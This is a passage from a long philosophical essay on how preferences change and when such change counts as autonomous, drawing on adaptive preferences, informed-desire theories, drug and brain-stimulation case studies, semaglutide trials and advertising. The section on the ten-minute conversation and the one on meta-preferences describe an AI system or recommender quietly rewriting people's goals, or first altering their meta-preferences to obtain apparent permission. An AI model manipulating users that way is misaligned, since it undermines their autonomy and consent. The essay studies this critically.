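In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story as his model of adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what a person can get. He thought this adaptation happens without the person noticing, as a way to escape frustration. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. Iris adapted, whereas someone who moved to the same village and worked at losing their taste for raw fish would be engaged in character planning.

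Elster also wanted to separate adaptation from learning. If Iris moves back to the coast and starts craving raw fish again, her dislike depended on her lack of options. If she has come to know mountain food well and still prefers it when she can have both, she may have learned from experience, and new options would not undo that learning.

The distinction matters for anyone who measures welfare by how far people get what they want. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting poverty may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A government that counted only their present desires might conclude that they lacked very little.

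But adapting without noticing isn't always bad. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Zinke thinks her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport so that she forgets about singing. If that works, her preferences will have shifted to fit her options, perhaps without her planning or noticing it. Most people would still think her parents had been kind.

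Deliberate planning can also be troubling. Suppose a woman whose employer cheats her trains herself to want no more than he pays. She knows what she is doing and why, so Elster's contrast counts in her favour, but her contentment doesn't make her wages fair. The problem seems to be her lack of better options, which would be just as wrong if she had gone on wanting more.

### What better-informed people would want

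Other theories concern what a person would want if they knew enough. Richard Arneson, whom Zinke quotes, defines a person's ideal preferences as those they would have after thinking carefully and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people vividly and repeatedly confront a desire with the relevant facts. He counted the desire as rational if it would survive. Peter Railton asks instead what a fully informed version of someone would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which are easier to digest.

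These theories deal well with the sister who stayed at home. If she would want to move to Glasgow once she had heard everything about the city, her present preference depends on what her brother left out, even though he never lied or bypassed her judgement. They deal less well with Hugo, who might learn all about the drug and still love raw fish. His taste would then be as well informed as anyone's.

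A more basic objection is that information can change a person. Ben would learn something from his first bite of raw fish, but the bite might also create his liking for it. We might then learn nothing about what he wanted before by finding out what he would want with full information. True information also changed Emil, who lost his taste for company because he learned that a friend had died.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed objections of this kind. Sobel doubts that one person could know from the inside what all their possible lives would be like. For example, the experience of living in a remote village may depend partly on not knowing any other way of life, and someone who remembered a dozen other lives could not have that experience. Rosati argues that a person might need different capacities and a different character to appreciate so many lives. Their fully informed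 self could then be so unlike them that they would have no reason to defer to it.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that the choice of conditions itself reflects preferences. Arneson's definition requires a calm mood, but some people feel they discover what they really want in moments of strong emotion. Choosing which mood to trust is part of deciding what sort of person to be, and more information about the options won't settle it.

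### How the tests sort the four cases

The table shows how Grace, Hugo, Iris and Jack do on each test.

| Test | Grace: argument | Hugo: covert conditioning | Iris: resignation | Jack: pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does the person endorse the new preference? | Passes | Passes if he is glad of the taste | Passes if she is glad to have lost the taste | Passes |
| Christman: would the person have accepted the process? | Passes | Fails | Unclear: she might have welcomed it as a relief | Passes |
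| Mele: did the process avoid bypassing the person's control, unless they arranged it? | Passes | Fails if he can't shed the taste | Fails if she could not have stopped it or undone it | Passes, because he arranged it |
| Elster: did the preference avoid adapting unnoticed to the options? | Passes | Passes, though the process was hidden | Fails | Passes |
| Brandt and Railton: would the preference survive full information? | Passes if the argument is sound | Passes if he still loves raw fish after learning about the drug | Passes if she still doesn't want it after learning why she stopped | Passes |

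Hugo is the one most people would say was wronged, but he fails only the tests for control or consent. He passes Elster's test because raw fish was always available to him, although he understood his change of taste no better than Iris understood hers. Jack passes every test, even though he acquired his taste from a chemical, without any evidence that raw fish is good.

### Taking a pill because the taste would pay

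Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A pill like Jack's would fulfill such a wish, but it is less clear that taking it would be rational. Jack thinks it would be useful to like raw fish, although he has no use for the fish itself as a means to anything.

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that the advantage of having different preferences can be a good reason to change one's preferences. In one of his examples, the toxin puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars tonight if by then you want to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you gain nothing by drinking and may find it impossible to want to. Macintosh suspects that people's preferences can change automatically once they see the advantage.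 If they can't, he thinks it would be rational to arrange the change with a pill, hypnosis or suitable company.

He holds that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the first set aims at. Suppose you want as many of my marbles as possible, and I am tired of guarding them. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, because then I could stop guarding the rest. If you keep your present desire, you will get none, so wanting as many as possible gives you a reason to give up that desire.

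Suppose Jack's father-in-law is a sushi chef who can always tell whether a guest is enjoying the food, and pleasing him would be worth 50 to Jack. Jack also expects to eat about 20 plates of raw fish after taking the pill. With his new taste, each would be worth 10 to him, compared with 0 for ordering something else. Someone who added up Jack's satisfaction over his whole life would credit the pill with 50 + 20 × 10 = 250. Macintosh would count only the 50, because the other 200 depends on a preference Jack does not have yet. If Jack already wants to enjoy a wider range of food, that wish counts too, but only as much as it matters to him now.

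Macintosh's way of counting gives a sensible answer to a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Zinke recalls. Somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake up every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and promises you a lifetime's supply. Accepting would give you many more satisfied desires, but most people don't want to accept, and on Macintosh's account they have no reason to.

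Macintosh argues that a desire can be satisfied after the person has stopped having it. For example, people buy life insurance because they want their families to be secure after they die, when they will no longer want anything. Macintosh gives this example in reply to the objection that you can't satisfy a desire by getting rid of it.

Suppose I will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. By the same reasoning, he thinks it would be rational to change, because you now want marbles, even though you would end up with five that you hated. Whether that is acceptable depends on how conflicts between earlier and later selves should be settled. The example suggests that Jack should ask how he will feel about a new taste as well as what it will get him.

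Macintosh also considers whether someone who changed their deepest preferences would still be the same person. He thinks they would be if their earlier preferences justified the change and caused it because they justified it, but perhaps not if somebody had chemically brainwashed them. This gives him his own way of distinguishing Jack's case from Hugo's, since Jack's old preferences led him to his new one and Hugo's played no part.

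Jack's new taste isn't a derived preference, even though he acquired it for a reason. If he later quarrels with his father-in-law, his reason for taking the pill will no longer apply, but he will still like raw fish. Grace, by contrast, should go back to wanting steak if she learns that her friend was wrong about cattle.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin and colleagues use "meta-preference" for a preference about what one's preferences are or will be, such as Jack's wish to like raw fish. They use "preference-change preference" for a preference about how one comes to have a preference. For example, Jack might want the taste but refuse the pill, because he would rather acquire it by eating raw fish until he liked it. People can therefore object to how they got a taste even if they are happy to have it, as Hugo well might.

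They draw on Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it prevents people from understanding why they have a preference. This explains what Hugo and Iris have in common. Each would give the wrong reason for their change, whereas Grace and Jack know exactly why they changed. Colburn's argument applies less well to the sister who stayed at home, because she knows that her brother's stories put her off Glasgow and is wrong only about why he chose those stories.

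Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should not automatically outweigh a strong first-order one. For example, a man who loves chocolate but mildly wishes he were indifferent to it has not thereby given his wife permission to change his taste.

Ammann also discusses how people come to value things before they can fully appreciate them, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. A man who finds jazz dull but suspects that he is missing something may go to concerts for weeks until he loves it. Ammann considers this change legitimate, unlike that of a woman who comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Legitimacy depends on the process, not on whether loving jazz is good. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can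 slow, stop or redirect it. A man who comes to love jazz through videos that a website keeps recommending to him would fall somewhere in between.

A person can agree to a change that they can't stop once it has started. Jack agreed to take the pill, but if it works overnight and permanently, he can't change his mind halfway. That might be a reason for him to be careful, but it hardly makes his new taste illegitimate, since people reasonably agree to operations that nobody can stop in the middle. Growing up is a harder case for Ammann's account, because children direct very little of their own upbringing. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and plans to test it against parenting and education.

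### A pleasant ten-minute conversation

Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree, and whether there is anything wrong with brainwashing people into betraying all their ideals. Almost everyone says no to the first, and most people say yes to the second. These answers conflict if the conversation is itself the brainwashing. What people care about can sometimes change in under ten minutes, as when they fall in love. Armstrong thought that no human could rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but that an AI system might be able to.

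Such a conversation might pass many of the tests. It need not involve drugs, threats or lies, and the listener could agree to it in advance and be free to walk away. They might endorse their new goals wholeheartedly afterwards. Asking people beforehand which methods of influence they accept wouldn't help much, because they would approve of friendly conversation. Armstrong points out that we don't know how much their approval depends on the assumption that a short conversation can't do very much.

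One response is to ask people about the effects of a method as well as the method itself. Hardly anyone would agree to a conversation after hearing that it would make them obey a stranger. Ashton and Franklin similarly suggest that systems that recommend films or music could warn users how a recommendation is likely to change their preferences. But to give an accurate warning, people would need to know the effects in advance. This approach would also be hard to apply to ordinary life, since nobody can predict what a new friend will lead them to want.

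It might be better to ask what the result of the conversation depended on. If the speaker could just as easily have persuaded the listener of the opposite view, the listener's new view depends on what the speaker wanted and not on the reasons for that view. Grace's friend probably could not have persuaded her with a bad argument, because Grace checked the argument. An irresistible speaker could persuade her of anything, and might sometimes happen to choose something true.

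This would still distinguish argument from manipulation when both took the form of pleasant talk, though not sharply, because most people find it easier to believe a charming friend than a dull one. It also works only for preferences that people can have reasons for. If a conversation gave someone a taste for raw fish, there might be no reasons that the taste should have depended on.

### Can meta-preferences be altered too?

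If a preference is acceptable because it fits a person's meta-preferences, a manipulator can change the meta-preferences first. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommendation system might do this, and then alter the user's other preferences with apparent permission. Zinke describes the general method. If a person does not want anyone to interfere with a preference, the manipulator removes that wish before changing the preference, and if a further wish protects that one, the manipulator removes the further wish first. She imagines a machine that could make everybody want exactly what is already the case. Its users would have no unsatisfied desires and no objection to the machine, but she finds it counterintuitive that anyone should have to plug themselves in.

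Adding another level of approval doesn't help, since someone could have tampered with that too. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways philosophers have tried to stop this regress. One is to look for something in the structure of a person's attitudes, as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman do. Frankfurt thinks that when someone commits themselves decisively to a desire, they have no further questions to ask about higher levels. But a thorough manipulator could implant that commitment as well, so his account explains why a person stops asking without showing that they are right to.

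Gerald Dworkin, Christman and Mele instead require that the person formed or assessed the desire in the right way. This reply is stronger against manipulators. The restaurant owner can change how Hugo feels about the drugging, and how Hugo feels about those feelings, but the owner cannot change the fact that he drugged Hugo's food. If secretly drugging someone's food is an unacceptable way to give them a taste, Hugo's taste remains unacceptable however many levels of approval the owner adds.

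Somebody still has to decide which methods are unacceptable. If we leave that to Hugo, we should at least ask what he thought before the first dose, when the owner had not yet influenced him. But those earlier attitudes began forming in childhood, before Hugo had any views about which ways of shaping his preferences were acceptable. That need not be a problem if autonomy requires only that he became able to assess the attitudes he acquired from his upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that oppression can distort a person's assessments as much as their desires, so some people may never have had an undistorted point of view to return to.

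Ashton and Franklin's more practical reply is that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than other preferences. Passing a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy. If meta-preferences are generally harder to change, a manipulator would need more time and be more likely to leave evidence. But serious illness and other transformative experiences can change meta-preferences too, and Ashton and Franklin say that nobody yet knows how easily a recommendation system could.

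Relying on what people wanted before the change would protect Hugo from the restaurant owner, but it would also let the racist veto the friendship that cured him. To avoid that, we would have to say that some changes are good for people even if they would not have agreed to them, but then we would be judging the new preference itself and not only how it came about.

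## Do drugs, brain stimulation and surgery reveal preferences or alter them?

Hugo's drugged dinners and Jack's pill are invented, but some medical treatments do change what people want. Grace's friend changed Grace's mind by giving her a reason. A tablet, an electrode or a scalpel doesn't give the patient a reason to want anything, but it could still reveal a preference if the patient already had one and something stood in its way. Similarly, new glasses are not a reason to like a painting, but a woman who puts them on may find that she loves a picture she had only seen as a blur.

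Suppose Kate has turned down parties for years. She starts taking an antidepressant, and now she goes to them and has a good time. The drug may have given her a new taste for company. On the disinhibition reading, she wanted company all along but held herself back, and the drug weakened her restraint. On the restoration reading, depression had kept her from enjoying company as she otherwise would have, and the drug lifted the depression. Or she may always have known that she would rather be at the party but lacked the energy to get dressed, in which case the drug changed only her ability to act on that preference.

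Kate's friends would see the same thing in all four cases. The restoration reading also raises the same problem as the case of Ben's first bite of raw fish, because it treats a readiness to enjoy parties as a preference Kate had while she wanted to stay at home.

### Wanting and liking

People usually enjoy the things they are drawn to, but a drug can change how strongly something draws a person without changing how much they enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how they came to separate the two in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge measured rats' pleasure by their facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. Rats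 that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without making them seem to enjoy it more.

Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate chocolate and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Marian Fischman let cocaine users press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they had pressed the two buttons equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

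Robinson and Berridge call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that it differs from ordinary wanting, which has a goal that a person can state. The pull depends more on cues, such as the sight of a bottle. Robinson and Berridge think repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people overreact to such cues for months or years. The drug's pull then grows, even if these people enjoy the drug no more than before.

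In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This fits poorly with Stigler and Becker's model of heroin, in which use rises because each dose yields less euphoria. Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that drug users generally come to enjoy their drugs less. But heroin may differ from alcohol, and people may not remember accurately how much they used to enjoy something.

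The clearest evidence that an intervention can create a want comes from experiments on rats. Rats normally avoid a rod that gives them painful shocks after touching it once or twice. When experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala as rats encountered the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Rats that received the same stimulation paired with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while those that received it paired with cocaine pursued cocaine and ignored sugar. If the stimulation had only revealed an existing preference, its effect should not have depended on what the experimenters paired it with.

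Addictive drugs can create a pull that guides choice, as a preference does, but that a person may disown and feel only when a cue is in sight. Whether the drugs change preferences depends partly on whether such a pull is a preference. If only considered wants count, the drugs interfere with preferences that may stay as they were.

### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Dopamine agonists treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, reports that 14% of the more than 3,000 patients in a 2010 survey by Weintraub and colleagues had at least one such compulsion, and that a third of those had several. The guideline also cites a French study that found a five-year incidence of 46%.

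These figures depend a good deal on what researchers count. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one such behaviour in about 45% of patients, but that figure includes excessive devotion to a hobby, and only 4.2% gambled pathologically. Not everyone who screens positive has a disorder, either. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes a study in which 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive, about the same proportion as among healthy people, and none of the 18 met the diagnostic criteria. So the disease alone does not seem to produce the compulsions.

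The compulsions usually ease when doctors lower the dose, according to *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease*. In the European survey, most of them were more common among patients taking agonists than among those who had stopped. The survey compared different people at one moment, but the likeliest bias would make the difference look smaller, since doctors often stop the drug because a patient has started to gamble. In the French study, Corvol and colleagues followed the same patients over time and reported that compulsions gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists.

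The drug may have given a patient who now gambles a new taste, or it may have weakened the restraint on an old one. Some patients also crave more of another Parkinson's drug, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribe, but Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't like it any more than other patients do. When patients with compulsions look at images related to their compulsions, L-dopa releases more dopamine in their brains than in those of other patients. Both findings suggest that the drug makes patients want certain things more. Lost restraint may contribute too, because most people already like food, sex and the chance of winning money.

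The same drugs lead one patient to gamble compulsively and another to buy shoes compulsively. Perhaps they amplify whatever a person was already slightly drawn to. Doctors could check by asking patients about their interests before the first dose and seeing whether later compulsions match. If a man who used to buy one lottery ticket a week now spends his pension on roulette, the drug has made a taste he already had many times stronger, so neither "new taste" nor "hidden taste" describes him well.

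### The tumour that came back

In 2003, Burns and Swerdlow described a 40-year-old man with no record of sexual interest in children who began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and made advances to his young stepdaughter. He later went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps control impulses. Surgeons removed the tumour, and he completed a treatment programme and returned home. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that a year later he had another headache and was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and his symptoms eased again after surgeons removed it.

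Because the behaviour came and went with the tumour, the tumour very probably caused it. But the tumour may not have created the man's interest in children. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* raises the possibility that he had an underlying orientation and expressed it once he lost control of his impulses. He had denied any such interest, but he might well have denied it even if he had it.

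The man's other symptoms suggest a third possibility. In hospital he propositioned the nurses, said he feared he would rape his landlady, and seemed unconcerned that he had wet himself. He may have lost restraint in general, or come to pursue almost any sexual opportunity, without any special interest in children before or after. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases that followed neurological damage or disease, and argues that such cases look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a real change in sexual interests. The expert consensus *Acquired Pedophilia* adds that the lesions occur in many parts of the brain and that nobody yet knows how they have this effect.

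The readings differ on whether the man should still have the interest after surgery. If the tumour had released an old interest, he would still have it but could restrain it again, whereas an interest the tumour had created should have gone. His good behaviour after the operation fits both readings, so telling them apart would require a measure of interest that doesn't rely on what he does or says.

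### Johnny Cash and the stimulator

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a chosen part of the brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. His electrodes stimulated the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

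Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else without tiring of it. When the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

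Mantione and colleagues do not think the music had become a new obsession, because Mr. B. felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort when he couldn't. They also suggest that stimulation made him more confident, and that the songs suited his new image of himself. He called himself "Mr. B. II" and felt like the hero of a film when he listened. If so, someone who believes tastes are fixed could say that he had always liked music that matched his mood, and that the stimulator had changed his mood.

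The patient went back to his old favourites when the batteries failed, which suggests that stimulation sustained the new taste. But his anxiety may also have returned, so we can't tell whether the stimulation acted on his taste in music or on his state of mind. He may also have noticed that the stimulator was off and expected to feel like his old self. His doctors could have learned more by switching it off on random days without telling him, and asking him to rate unfamiliar songs by Cash and by other singers with deep voices. An experiment like that on a single patient can provide good evidence of cause and effect, but not of how common the effect is.

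Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, and they don't write up patients whose taste in music stays the same. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues have criticised philosophers for basing large claims about personality change on a few such reports. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that claims should match the evidence, but they doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. One difficulty is that relief from 46 years of illness can itself change a man, and a randomised trial would count that change as an effect of stimulation, along with any change the electrode caused directly.

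Leentjens and colleagues reported a harder case in 2004. Stimulation let a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease move well but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it he was mentally competent but so disabled that he would have had to live in a nursing home. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He may have accepted the mania only because he wanted to move, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred being manic or thought the manic man was his real self.

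### Patients who say they are themselves again

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer wrote in *Listening to Prozac* about Tess, a depressed woman who had spent much of her life looking after others. On Prozac she became confident and sociable, and she lost interest in an unhappy attachment to a married man. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer that she was not herself, though she had been that way for nearly all her life and had been confident for only a matter of months.

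Her remark fits the restoration reading, since she spoke as if the drug had revealed a self that had been there all along. But people also say "I'm not myself" when they miss a state they prefer. Jack could say the same if his pill wore off and raw fish disgusted him again, even though his taste for it had been entirely new.

Some people who have recovered from anorexia say that, while they were ill, being thin mattered more to them than staying alive, and they now disown that value. Other patients regard the illness as part of who they are. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) cites Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope's observation that patients with psychiatric disorders disagree about whether their symptoms belong to their true selves. If we believe the patients who disown the illness, we need a reason not to believe those who see it as part of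 themselves.

Pugh and colleagues cite a review of social psychology experiments by George Newman and others, which found that people tend to attribute good traits, especially morally good ones, to a person's true self. This bias may be why it seems natural to say that Prozac revealed the real Tess but that an agonist changed the gambler, even though both took a drug that acts on the brain and came to want things they had not pursued before. If Tess had become confident and ruthless, her friends would probably have said that Prozac had changed her.

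Tess's case and the gambler's may still differ. Depression blunts enjoyment in general, so Prozac could have removed a known obstacle for Tess. Nobody has found a comparable obstacle that kept the gambler out of casinos. But Tess had been unhappy for so long that she may have had no healthy earlier period to compare with her life on Prozac, whereas a patient who developed anorexia at 16 can at least ask her parents what she cared about at 12.

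### Semaglutide and the wish to drink

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Patients taking it began to report losing interest in alcohol, and researchers have since tested it against a placebo in people with alcohol use disorder. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low weekly doses to people who were not trying to drink less (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*). Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave higher doses to people with obesity who had sought treatment, and also offered everyone cognitive behavioural therapy (*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*). Joseph Schacht and colleagues tested daily tablets, and AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes the results.

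| | Hendershot and colleagues | Klausen and colleagues | Schacht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48, not seeking treatment | 108, seeking treatment | 50, seeking treatment |
| Length | 9 weeks | 26 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Fell more than on placebo | everyday craving, heavy drinking days | everyday craving, heavy drinking days | everyday craving, heavy drinking days |
| No clear difference from placebo | number of drinking days | number of days without alcohol | craving when shown alcohol in the clinic |

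In Klausen and colleagues' trial, patients drank heavily on about 57% of days at the start. By the end, that share had fallen by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo. Craving, measured on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. Patients reported their drinking from memory, but a marker of alcohol in the blood also fell on semaglutide and didn't change on placebo.

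The craving scores are less reliable because patients may have guessed what they were taking. In Schacht's trial, people on placebo were more likely than those on semaglutide to guess their group correctly, and people who know they are on placebo may report more craving out of disappointment. The trial also did not show a clear effect on its main outcome, craving when researchers showed people alcohol. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, cues trigger the pull to drink, so one might have expected the clearest effect there.

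Perhaps the drug doesn't act mainly on craving. In Klausen and colleagues' trial, 57% of patients on semaglutide reported nausea and 24% reported an aversion to food, compared with 7% and 2% on placebo. If a woman stops drinking wine because it now makes her feel sick, she has learned something about its effects, and her derived preference has changed, though her taste for wine may be the same. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, list other indirect routes, such as feeling full sooner and losing weight. Weight loss probably doesn't explain Schacht's results, since weight change did not differ significantly between the two groups.

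Hendershot and colleagues also watched people drink in a laboratory. Participants had their favourite drink in front of them and could earn money by delaying the first sip for up to 50 minutes. They could then drink freely for two hours. Those on semaglutide drank less, but they did not delay the first sip longer and were no more likely to refuse the drink altogether. If the drug had made them want the first drink less, they would probably have waited longer. It looks more as if they felt they had had enough sooner, although only 25 people provided complete data on how much they drank.

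*Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* reports that exenatide, a related drug, reduced the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a reward area of the brain. Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking days in the group as a whole, so a weaker brain response to alcohol cues need not mean that people drink less.

Suppose semaglutide does reduce craving. Liam, who resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, values a sober evening at 6 and an evening of drinking at 2, but craving adds 7 to the drinking, for a total of 9, so he drinks. If the drug cuts the craving from 7 to 3, the total for drinking falls to 5 and he stays sober. Mona has the same craving and also values a sober evening at 6, but she doesn't want to cut down because she values the drinking itself at 8. The drug lowers her total for drinking from 15 to 11, which is still well above 6, so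 she goes on drinking.

The drug weakened craving in both Liam and Mona. Liam already wanted to be sober, so its effect on him is naturally described as stopping craving from interfering with what he wanted. That description doesn't fit Mona, who had no wish to be sober. Whether a treatment removes interference therefore depends on what else the patient wants as well as on what the drug does. A treatment can also remove interference and change a preference at the same time. Liam became better able to act on a wish he already had, and his craving weakened, which is a changed preference if cravings are preferences.

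Hendershot and colleagues' participants were more like Mona, which could explain why they drank less at a sitting but not on fewer days. The low dose might explain that just as well. Singh and Das note that no randomised trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop taking the drug.

### What counts as the true self

Pugh and colleagues distinguish two views of authenticity, or living in accordance with one's true self. Essentialists hold that people discover a self that already exists, while existentialists hold that people create themselves by choosing which parts of themselves to endorse. An essentialist can say that brain stimulation revealed or hid a preference, but this assumes a hidden self that may not exist. Whether stimulation revealed a preference or changed it matters less to an existentialist, who counts whatever the patient wholeheartedly endorses as authentic, however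 recent it is.

Erler and Hope object that the existentialist view does not help the people who most need an answer. If a patient wants to know which desires are really hers so that she can decide which to commit herself to, she learns little from hearing that the desires she commits herself to will be hers.

Another disagreement is over whether one can judge if a person's true self is showing at a given moment without looking at their history. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think one can. A woman who has had severe obsessions for decades might be truer to herself without them, even though they dominate the story of her life. Pugh and colleagues agree that her history doesn't rule this out, since she may never have valued her obsessions. But they think a momentary judgement has no basis, because if stimulation has changed her values, one can't use her present values to check whether the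 change is authentic.

They propose that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. In their sense, valuing something means believing that it is good, so values usually last longer than moods and a person can defend them with reasons. They recommend that patients reflect over time on changes in their moods and behaviour, both with the stimulator on and with it off. This would work well for a man who regrets his gambling whenever the drug wears off. It is less clear how it would apply to a woman who has had anorexia since she was 12, whose friendships, routines and pride may all have grown up around being thin. Her wish to be thin could fit her other values better than a wish to recover would.

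Felicitas Kraemer emphasises what patients feel under stimulation. Some feel alienated from themselves, and others feel that they have become themselves for the first time. She uses the case of the manic Dutch patient to argue that authenticity and autonomy can conflict, because a person may feel most authentic in a state in which he can't make competent decisions. These feelings matter to how well a treatment has gone, but they are weak evidence of an earlier preference, since stimulation that changes a person's mood can presumably also change which states feel authentic to them.

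How a treatment works also matters. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that stimulation might act on a patient's desires, her self-control or her emotions. If it weakened her desire to be thin, it would alter a preference. If it strengthened her self-control, it might help her act on an existing wish to eat. If it calmed a terror of food, she might feel hunger that the terror had masked. Two patients who gained the same weight might therefore have changed in quite different ways.

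### Reversing, raising the dose and asking the patient

If an effect disappears when treatment stops, that helps to show that the treatment caused it, but not whether the treatment revealed a preference or altered one. Glasses reveal what is there, and the blur still returns when one takes them off. Mr. B.'s new taste vanished when the stimulation was turned off, but this would have happened whether the stimulation had created the taste or allowed him to feel a taste he already had.

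What remains after someone stops taking the drug is more informative, though not conclusive. If Kate discovers on an antidepressant that she enjoys company, she should still remember this when she stops taking it, even if her depression returns and parties feel flat. She might say, "I know I like parties when I'm well." A woman whose taste the drug had created could also remember enjoying parties, but she would have no reason to treat the memory as evidence of what she had been missing all those years. Yet she might say the same words as Kate. A lasting effect is no easier to interpret, because a taste created by a drug can also last, as Jack's did.

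A larger effect at a higher dose is likewise good evidence that the drug is the cause. In the French study, compulsions were more common among patients who had taken higher doses of agonists. The way the effect changes with dose could also help show whether a drug reveals a preference or alters it. Suppose a party was worth 8 to Kate before she became depressed and 2 during the depression. A treatment that only removes the depression can bring the value back to 8 at most. If doubling the dose raises it to 12, the illness can't have been hiding the last 4 points. This test needs a reliable record of what she valued before the illness. It also can't prove that a drug only removes the depression, because a drug that creates tastes might happen to level off at 8 too.

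Patients' endorsement of a treatment often has more to do with whether it was worth having than with whether it revealed or altered their preferences. Maartje Schermer discusses a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her stimulator although it had not reduced her symptoms. Her psychiatrist ended the treatment anyway. The woman endorsed her new state, but her happiness can't have come from removing her illness.

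A patient's approval of her new preferences is better evidence that a treatment revealed them if the approval doesn't depend on the treatment. If she approves only while brain stimulation is on, the stimulation may be causing her approval. Tess still wanted to be the confident woman after she stopped taking Prozac, so it is hard to claim that the drug had merely made her approve of its effects, although she had by then enjoyed them for months. It would have been better still to ask her before she started the drug, but even then, if she had said she longed to be confident and sociable, she might have been describing a self she was hiding or one she hoped to become.

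## Does media influence inform people or alter what they want?

Advertisements, soap operas and chatbots use words and pictures that people understand, so they can give people reasons to want things, which a pill or an electrode can't. They can also affect people without giving them reasons, as the letter about a friend's death affected Emil. Economists disagree about whether advertising works mostly by giving reasons or mostly without them.

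### Three accounts of advertising

Suppose Nora has walked past a brand of sparkling water for years. Then she sees an advertisement in which a rower drinks it, and the next day she buys a bottle.

On the informative account, she learned something from the advertisement, perhaps that the water contains little salt or that the corner shop sells it. This changed her derived preference but not her tastes. On the persuasive account, the advertisement gave her a new taste for the brand.

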